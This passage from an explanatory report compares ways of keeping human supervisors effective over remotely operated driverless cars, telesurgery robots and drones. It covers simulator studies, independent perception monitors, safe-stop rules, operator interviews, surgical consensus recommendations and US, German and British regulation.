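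Wang and colleagues divided 48 drivers into four equal groups for an experiment in a moving simulator. One group had no extra display, one saw boxes around everything the car had detected, one saw the car's planned path as a green line, and one saw both the boxes and the line. In each silent failure, the display reflected the car's error, so a pedestrian had no box or the green line ran straight through them.

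Drivers with boxes rated their situation awareness 0.61 points higher than drivers with no display, on a scale up to 7. Drivers with both boxes and the path rated their awareness lower than those with boxes alone, perhaps because the display was cluttered. But none of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over in time. The researchers found only an indirect effect, in which displays raised awareness ratings and drivers with higher ratings took over more often.

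This indirect effect is hard to interpret because drivers rated their awareness after each event. Someone who had just avoided a pedestrian would feel more aware than someone who had just hit one. The lack of a direct effect isn't conclusive either. Each group had only 12 drivers, and the researchers calculated that the experiment had a 43 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They cite earlier work in which projecting the planned path onto the windscreen did improve responses to silent failures.

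The results for trust are more worrying. The car failed in every event the researchers tested, yet showing the planned path raised trust by about 16 points, and showing both the path and the boxes raised it by about 21. Average trust across all drivers was 46. A display can therefore make people trust a car more without clearly helping them catch its mistakes.

The line should also work better than the boxes, because a driver can see that a plan is bad when the line runs through a pedestrian, but has to notice that a box is missing among many correct ones. The experiment was too small to show whether it does.

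### Reporting brittleness

All these displays depend on what the vehicle's software has detected or calculated. A car can measure and report how faint the lane markings are, how much further it can steer, or how much its sensors disagree, and each of these can reveal trouble before the car fails. Brittle control is dangerous mainly when none of the software's measurements change before the failure.

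A confidence score can be accurate on average and still be useless for warning a supervisor that control is failing. If a controller handles every junction correctly except the one in a thousand with temporary signals, where it always fails, then a constant score of 99.9 percent is perfectly calibrated on average but gives no warning of the failures. A useful score would fall at temporary signals, and engineers can check whether it does only if they think to test those junctions.

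An independent monitor looks for errors by a different method. Graf describes one for cameras. The car's software first labels each part of the image with a category such as road, vehicle or sky. A second neural network then draws a realistic picture from the labels alone, and the monitor compares this with the original. If the software has labelled traffic cones as something else, the redrawn picture won't contain cones, and the monitor highlights the difference. The operator sees a warning sign beside the mislabelled part of the scene.

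Graf tested the warning signs on 15 people, who looked at a simulated junction with an unfamiliar construction site for seven or ten seconds and then answered questions about it. After seven seconds, they scored an average of 40 percent with the signs and 10 percent without. After ten seconds, they scored 80 percent with the signs. Graf reports the ten-second score without signs as 50 percent in the text but 37.5 percent in the table.

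These gains are large, but each average comes from only four or five people, and the statistical test appears to have used four. The participants knew that the car had requested help. The experiment suggests that a monitor can help an operator understand a request sooner. It doesn't test whether an operator busy with other cars would respond to a warning about a car that hadn't requested help.

A monitor helps less if it fails in the same conditions as the main software. Suppose the main software misreads one scene in 1,000 and the monitor misses 10 percent of those errors. If their failures are independent, an error gets past both in one scene in 10,000. If they share a camera and fog obscures the image, the monitor might miss 60 percent of the errors, raising the rate to six in 10,000. Graf's monitor uses the same image as the software it checks. It would probably miss the taped stop sign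 if the labels said only "traffic sign", because the redrawn image would still show a traffic sign.

False alarms limit the benefit too. If the monitor also flags 1 percent of the scenes that the software read correctly, 1,000 scenes produce about ten false alarms and 0.9 real ones. About one alarm in 12 is real, so a supervisor would soon have good reason to doubt them. A company could have the car slow down at each alarm without involving anyone, but most of the slowdowns would be unnecessary.

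### When stopping is the remedy

A driverless vehicle must be able to reach a safe state without its supervisor's help. Brecht and colleagues explain that SAE's standard requires the vehicle to reach a minimal risk condition before its automated driving system disengages. This usually means stopping somewhere the risk is low. The vehicle then stays there until a person solves the problem or collects the vehicle.

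A remotely driven car also needs a rule for deciding that the link has failed. In a simple method, the station sends a message at regular intervals and the car brakes if none arrives within a set time. A limit of 300 milliseconds would stop the car during a 500-millisecond delay like the worst case that May Mobility reported. A limit of one second would avoid such stops, but at 50 km/h the car would travel 13.9 metres before it started to brake. Each message also needs to include the time the station sent it, because otherwise a backlog of old commands could look like a working link.

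Graf's corridor helps the driver prepare for such a stop by showing the road it would need. At 15 km/h, the car travels 6.5 metres during the delays he assumed, which total 1.55 seconds. Braking at 7 metres per second squared adds another 1.2 metres. If the driver keeps that strip clear, the car can stop safely at any moment, unless someone walks into the strip after the link has failed. The car's own sensors would then have to detect that person.

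Stopping can be dangerous. A driver approaching a stationary car at 110 km/h, who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 113 metres to stop. If the car has stopped in a traffic lane just beyond a bend and is visible from only 80 metres away, that driver can't avoid it by braking alone. It would be safer for the car to continue slowly to the hard shoulder if its steering and sensors still worked. On a level crossing, almost any movement off the tracks would be better than stopping.

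In the 2023 Cruise crash in San Francisco, the car caused further harm by dragging the pedestrian as it pulled over, a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk. A fixed rule to clear the road failed there because staying still would have been safer, but a fixed rule to stop immediately would fail at the level crossing. The right choice depends on an accurate view of the scene, which the car may have lost by the time it has to choose.

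Other machines have fewer options. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its lost-link program has to keep it flying, and the crashes at Nogales and Kanoya showed how much such a program depends on the state of the engine and controls. A surgical robot can freeze, but if its instrument is holding tissue that moves by a centimetre with each breath, a rigid stop may tear the tissue. Opening the jaws would prevent this, but it would restart the bleeding if the instrument was holding a bleeding vessel shut. The robot would need to identify what it was holding, or someone at the bedside would have to decide whether to open the jaws.

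Many vehicles may also stop at once, as they did in the San Francisco blackout. An automatic stop also doesn't help with a silent failure unless something else detects the failure. An independent monitor could trigger the stop, but its false alarms would leave cars standing in traffic.

### Remedies compared

The table separates noticing that a machine is failing from controlling it and from spotting hazards on the road.

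| Remedy | Loss it addresses | Best evidence | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive display | Delay | Graf: 32 people in a simulator with a 400 ms delay | Control, slightly |
| Motion scaling | Delay | Calculations from the crossover model | Control in theory; detection may get worse |
| Paths or commands | Dependence on real-time control | Brecht and colleagues: ratings by eight experts; *Guiding, not Driving*: usability ratings by 14 | Neither was measured |
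| Alert that a car may need help | Missed failures | Bogg and Birrell: 24 people monitoring up to nine cars | Fewer unnecessary interventions, but also fewer necessary ones |
| Boxes around hazards | Missed hazards | Srinivasan and colleagues: 37 people watching videos | Detection of road hazards, slightly; machine faults not tested |
| Display of detections and planned path | Missed failures | Wang and colleagues: 48 drivers in a simulator | Awareness ratings and trust; no significant direct effect on takeovers |
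| Independent monitor | Silent failures | Graf: 15 people viewing one scene | Understanding of the scene after a request for help; silent failures not tested |
| Automatic stop | Lost supervision | Calculations and incident records | Neither; it replaces the supervisor's response |

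## What operators and expert panels say, and what rules require

Experiments on remote control last minutes or hours, so they provide little evidence about what months of remote work are like. Accounts from people who do the work are good evidence of how tiring it is and how long it takes to learn, but they can't include failures that nobody noticed.

### Remote drivers

In *How Well Do Drivers Adapt to Remote Operation?*, Hardin, Salvini and colleagues surveyed 16 people whose main job was remote driving and interviewed four remote drivers for about half an hour each. The questionnaire sample is small and comes from five companies in a young industry.

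Eleven of the 16 interviewees found remote driving more stressful than sitting in the car as a safety driver, and nobody found it less stressful. One said that 100 kilometres of remote driving at 25 km/h in a busy area felt like 1,000 kilometres at 250 km/h. Both journeys take four hours, so the comparison is about how intense the work feels. Most drivers never drove for more than two hours at a time.

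Drivers disagreed about how long it takes to adapt to the delay. Some said they adapted within one or two drives, while others needed weeks or months. One interviewee said full adjustment could take up to six months. They probably meant different things by adapting, since a driver may feel comfortable with the delay before they can brake accurately. Training mostly relied on drivers' own estimates of their ability, and companies had no shared standard. The interviewees suggested testing reaction times and evasive manoeuvres with a safety driver in the car, which would be more objective.

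Experienced drivers still found delay the greatest difficulty. They considered networks in major cities good enough, but normally drove below 35 miles per hour. They wanted the car's maximum speed to fall automatically when the connection got worse. One driver described feeling "completely disempowered" when the link failed, even though the car could handle the emergency by itself. Another recommended a separate telephone link so that the operator could still talk to passengers or the police.

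The drivers rejected one common worry about remote work. Royal Holloway's *Situation awareness for remote operators of automated vehicles* (2021) warns that operators who are in no personal danger may feel detached and underestimate risks. When Hardin and colleagues asked the drivers about this, one replied, "We don't have that sensation. Ever." Others agreed, and Hardin's team thinks a strong sense of responsibility kept them alert.

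This is believable for people who steer the whole time. It is weaker evidence about someone who waits for requests from 40 cars, because none of the participants worked mainly as a supervisor or assistant. Even the drivers had trouble noticing some things. Operators of heavy goods vehicles wanted an alert if the vehicle began to roll, because a roll is hard to see on video, though a driver in the cab would probably feel it.

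### Joining a scene partway through

A remote assistant also has to understand a scene they have not been watching. In *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, a review of earlier research, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) argue that the usual account of situation awareness doesn't fit this job because it assumes that people build their understanding as events unfold around them. A remote operator instead "drops in" and has to start from nothing.

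In field trials, Scholtz and colleagues measured how long remote operators took to understand why a semi-autonomous vehicle needed help. Operators took about 29 seconds when the vehicle reported that its plan had failed, but 162 seconds when it could not identify the cause. In another study, drivers inside automated cars took about 3 seconds on average to take over on the road, but the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. The semi-autonomous vehicles were also crossing rough terrain rather than carrying passengers through a city.

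Still, the difference between 29 and 162 seconds shows how much an explanation from the vehicle can help. In the earlier staffing example, spending half a minute understanding each scene cut the limit from 11 vehicles per person to about 7.7, and spending 162 seconds would cut it to 3.7. A silent failure comes with no explanation, so a supervisor who happens to spot one may need the longer time to work out what is wrong.

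Mutzenich and colleagues also point out that remote operators can have advantages over a driver in the car, because they can use the vehicle's advanced sensors and information from the rest of the fleet. These could warn them of a hazard before it is visible from the driver's seat.

### Surgeons

Surgeons have given less testimony, and most of it consists of ratings of individual operations. *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* reports five consecutive operations in which the remote surgeon, the bedside surgeon and the anaesthesia team each filled in a rating form. The console reported a delay of about 12 milliseconds. The median rating for noticeable delay and frozen video was 1 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5.

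In the first operation, however, a local cable came loose and interrupted the surgeon's commands, so the bedside surgeon had to take over. Remote control was lost in one of the five operations, although the ratings suggest an almost perfect link. Questions about delay and freezing don't measure how often a connection fails completely.

Surgeons report problems that would not be apparent from a single technical figure. *A Review of Robotic Surgery* describes a test on artificial models over 300 kilometres. Commands took 18 milliseconds, which on its own would have suggested an excellent connection, but video took 350 milliseconds and the surgeon found the three-dimensional picture inadequate.

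*Pioneering telesurgery in gynecology* describes the first telesurgical hysterectomy between two European sites. The sound was poor at times, so the team limited speech to essential surgical instructions. This kept the instructions clear, but it may also have discouraged bedside assistants from mentioning in passing that something seemed odd. The team concluded that the assistants must be able to manage by themselves if they lose contact with the surgeon.

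### What self-reports miss

Hardin's interviewees felt their camera views and alerts were enough to detect stressful situations, such as a cyclist suddenly changing lanes. They may be right, but a driver who never saw the cyclist wouldn't know there was anything to report. Their companies logged near misses and discussed them afterwards, but the logs would also omit events the driver didn't notice, unless someone else saw them or the vehicle recorded them.

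In the Swedish simulator experiments, only three of 88 participants recognised that the delay had changed, so the other 85 could honestly have reported no change. Jernberg and Andersson write that participants who noticed the change without being told seemed more frustrated. Low frustration in a survey could therefore mean either that the connection is good or that respondents haven't noticed it is bad.

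People may also withhold what they know. Some drivers hesitated to join Hardin's study because it might draw attention to the drawbacks of remote driving, even though the researchers had promised anonymity. Drivers also worried that an accident could damage their company and the whole industry.

Researchers can check situation awareness more directly. Linkov and Vanžura (2021), in *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, recommend testing remote drivers on a closed circuit and interrupting them with questions, especially about things they would feel if they were in the car, such as the slope of the road. Because these interruptions would be unsafe in real traffic, they suggest using eye trackers and observer ratings there. An eye tracker can show whether an operator looked at a warning, but not whether the operator understood it.

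### What telesurgery panels recommend

Expert panels have drawn up recommendations because hospitals that want to start telesurgery can't wait for complete evidence. *International multispecialty consensus statement and expert opinion of best practices in telesurgery* (Patel, Collins and colleagues, 2025) is one example. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the group thinks. This method shows where experts agree but doesn't produce new patient data.

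The Clinical Robotic Surgery Association used a different method at its conference on 19 November 2025. Five panels presented evidence and proposals, participants discussed and voted on them, and a jury of ten people without expertise in remote surgery reviewed the results. *Clinical Recommendations for Remote Robotic Assisted Surgery*, by Fong, Raptis and colleagues, reports the 21 recommendations the jury approved. At least three people co-wrote both this paper and the Delphi statement, so the two groups aren't fully independent.

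The table gives the association's positions on the subjects most relevant to a failing robot or link.

| Subject | Recommendation | Quality of evidence, as graded by the panels |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Total below 300 ms, ideally below 200 ms | Moderate |
| Backup link | Spare network capacity with automatic switching, and 99.999% uptime | Moderate |
| Local surgeon | Someone able to do the operation or control bleeding | Low |
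| Training | Simulated emergencies, including lost communication, before the programme starts | High |
| Conversation | Sound and video between the teams as reliable as the robot's own link | Low |
| Warnings | System tells both teams about changes that could affect performance | Low |

The delay limit has some experimental support, but the technical panel relied mainly on guidelines from an industry consortium. The experiments found a gradual decline in performance, so someone had to decide how much was acceptable. The consensus limit is close to the 330-millisecond limit that *Telemedicine Applications in the Era of COVID-19* reports from early exercises without patients, and well above the 100 milliseconds that Nankaku and colleagues suggested after testing people on moving targets. Asif, Javaid and colleagues (2026) ask in *Latency thresholds in telesurgery* whether current clinical claims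 about delay are too optimistic.

The acceptable delay also depends on the remote surgeon's role. *From the operating room to the cloud* suggests that delays of 400 to 500 milliseconds can be acceptable when an expert only gives advice, compared with 200 to 300 milliseconds when the expert controls the instruments. Remote assistance of vehicles differs from remote driving in the same way, since an assistant gives advice while a driver controls the vehicle.

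An uptime of 99.999 percent allows about 5.3 minutes of failure a year. Spread evenly, that would be about a tenth of a second in a three-hour operation, but a link could also fail for five minutes straight while the surgeon was closing a torn artery and still meet the target. This is a good reason to require a backup, although a backup network might not have helped in the Brazilian operation, because the fault was in a local cable.

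The panel's position on a local surgeon depends more on judgement. The panel holds that the surgeon should be in the operating room during the critical parts of high-risk operations, and that being elsewhere on the site is enough for other operations. It based this division on bleeding and conversion rates in ordinary robotic surgery, which indicate how often an emergency might arise but not how much safer patients are with the surgeon in the room than elsewhere on the site.

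The paper defines high risk as more than a 1.5 percent chance of major bleeding that requires a transfusion. It uses gallbladder removal as an example of a low-risk operation, but one database in its table gives a transfusion rate of 2.0 percent for nearly 234,000 robotic gallbladder removals. If enough of those transfusions followed major bleeding, a hospital might have to treat this common operation as high risk.

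Even so, requiring a local surgeon seems sensible. In the Brazilian series, the bedside surgeon was able to take over when the cable came loose. A smaller Chinese trial, *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China*, took much the same precautions as the randomised one. It had a local surgeon at a second console and required its surgeons to have done at least 500 robotic operations. Both precautions make telesurgery safer, but they also make it harder to offer in places that have no surgeons, and serving those places is one of the main reasons for wanting it.

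The panel graded the evidence for training as high, but few telesurgery operations have gone wrong, so the grade may reflect experience with surgical simulation more generally. Practising an announced communication failure teaches a team how to respond. Secretly disconnecting the sound partway through an exercise would also show how long the team takes to notice. The recommendations include warnings about changes in the network and other conditions, but the system can warn only about changes it detects.

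All 21 recommendations have a "strong" grade, even though the panels rated the evidence for ten of them as low or very low. A strong grade can be reasonable when the burden of a precaution is small compared with the harm it might prevent. Two recommendations received 76 and 78 percent of the expert vote, below the association's threshold of 80 percent. The published figures may come from votes taken before participants changed the wording.

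Some of the authors work for Medtronic, Johnson & Johnson and other companies that would benefit from wider use of telesurgery. The jury, which was meant to limit such bias, unanimously approved every recommendation. Its members could probably judge whether a local surgeon was a sensible precaution more easily than whether 300 milliseconds was the right limit.

The European Association of Urology published an opinion article in 2025 setting out its telesurgery policy, which covers patient safety, training, consent and oversight (Vattikuti Foundation, *EAU Telesurgery Standards Published*, 2025).

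### Whether to restrict remote roles

Surgical panels recommend a qualified person beside each patient, while driverless car companies want to remove the person from each vehicle. Koopman explains that this helps companies deliver the cost savings they have promised, because a remote operator might oversee several cars and a safety driver can look after only one.

In their review *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2026) criticize business models in which one person would supervise more than 30 vehicles. They argue that these models wrongly treat a remote operator as a simple replacement for a safety driver, because the remote operator has a delayed and less reliable view, divides their attention between vehicles, and may be less able to intervene in time. They conclude that companies should develop some remote roles but restrict or avoid others, even where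 the technology works.

Suppose an operator costs $40 an hour and, as in the earlier example, looks at each video in turn for 5 seconds, while a failure is visible for 10 seconds.

| Vehicles per operator | Cost per vehicle per hour | Chance that the operator sees some of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40.00 | 100% |
| 4 | $10.00 | 75% |
| 10 | $4.00 | 30% |
| 30 | $1.33 | 10% |

Most of the saving comes from the first few vehicles. Going from one vehicle to four saves $30 an hour per vehicle, while going from ten to 30 saves only another $2.67. A fleet of 3,000 cars running all day and night would still save about $70 million a year by going from ten to 30.

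A company could reply that its software is safe enough without operators catching silent failures. The low detection rate would then matter less, and the company would need only enough staff to answer requests. But it couldn't also claim that human supervision protects the public from mistakes the software doesn't recognise. Bogg and colleagues' argument is strongest against companies that rely on that protection while giving each operator dozens of vehicles to watch.

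### Laws and proposals

In 2018, California began allowing tests of cars without a driver on board. Its rules defined a remote operator as someone outside the driver's seat who monitors the car, can talk to its occupants, and may also be able to drive it or bring it to a safe stop. Operators needed the right class of driving licence and training from the company. The rules required a communication link but set no maximum delay, no limit on vehicles per operator, and no test of whether operators noticed failures. The state proposed a broad revision in April 2025, so the 2018 text shows what regulators first thought necessary but is not a reliable guide to current requirements.

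Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to require a "technical supervisor" for autonomous vehicles. This person must be able to switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes. The act requires a sufficiently stable radio link but gives no figure for delay. If the link breaks, the vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. The act does not specify how many vehicles one person may supervise.

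The supervisor's main duties under the German act begin when the vehicle signals that it needs a decision or should be switched off. A supervisor could therefore meet all the act's requirements and still miss a failure that the vehicle doesn't signal. A separate German regulation allows remote driving for a five-year trial period that began on 1 December 2025.

In Britain, the Law Commission advised the government in 2023 that no law expressly required a driver to be inside the vehicle. Hardin and colleagues report that the Commission suggested remote drivers should work in the same country as their vehicles, and recommended special training, regular health checks and frequent breaks.

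In the United States, members of Congress have proposed several bills. On 31 March 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) announced that he was working on legislation to set standards for remote assistants' location, qualifications and delay, and to make companies report on their work. The announcement did not give a figure for the delay limit or mention a staffing ratio or a test of whether assistants notice failures. In a report on the seven companies published the same day, his office argued that safeguards should be much stricter for vehicles with no safety driver on board.

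The BUILD America 250 Act, a transport bill, would direct the Department of Transportation to set safety standards for driverless trucks that cross state lines. According to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026), it would also require all the trucks' remote drivers and assistants to be in the United States or a U.S. territory.

That would be a poor substitute for a limit on delay, because it would allow an operator in Guam, about 9,300 kilometres from San Francisco, but not one in Tijuana, just across the border from San Diego. Security is another reason to restrict location. When Senator Markey began his inquiry, his office also warned that hostile actors might physically take over an overseas centre and gain control of thousands of vehicles.

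Other bills could affect remote supervision less directly. Senator Markey introduced the AV Safety Data Act on 29 January 2026. According to his office, it would make companies report the miles their vehicles travel and their unplanned stops. This would help the public judge how often cars get stuck, but the count of unplanned stops would not include errors in which a car keeps moving, such as wrongly driving past a school bus.

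The Stay in Your Lane Act, which Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in December 2025, would restrict automated driving systems to conditions in which they are safe. This would address brittle control more directly than a rule about operators, if someone has identified the unsafe conditions in advance. Another bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would clarify the powers of the federal road safety regulator and make crash data more transparent, according to *Latta Introduces Legislation to Safeguard Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from Representative Latta's office.

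American rules for small drones that took effect in 2016 required the pilot or an observer to be able to see the aircraft without binoculars, and they barred anyone from flying more than one drone at a time. The FAA could waive either requirement. Pilots also had to pass a written test, but it didn't measure whether they would notice a failure in flight.

A pilot who keeps the drone in sight can check on it without relying on its cameras or radio link. If the video freezes, the pilot can look up and see that the drone is still moving. Pilots lose that check when they fly beyond visual line of sight. In August 2025 the FAA proposed general rules for such flights that would replace most individual waivers. Under the proposal, the aircraft's automation would do most of the flying and people would oversee it.
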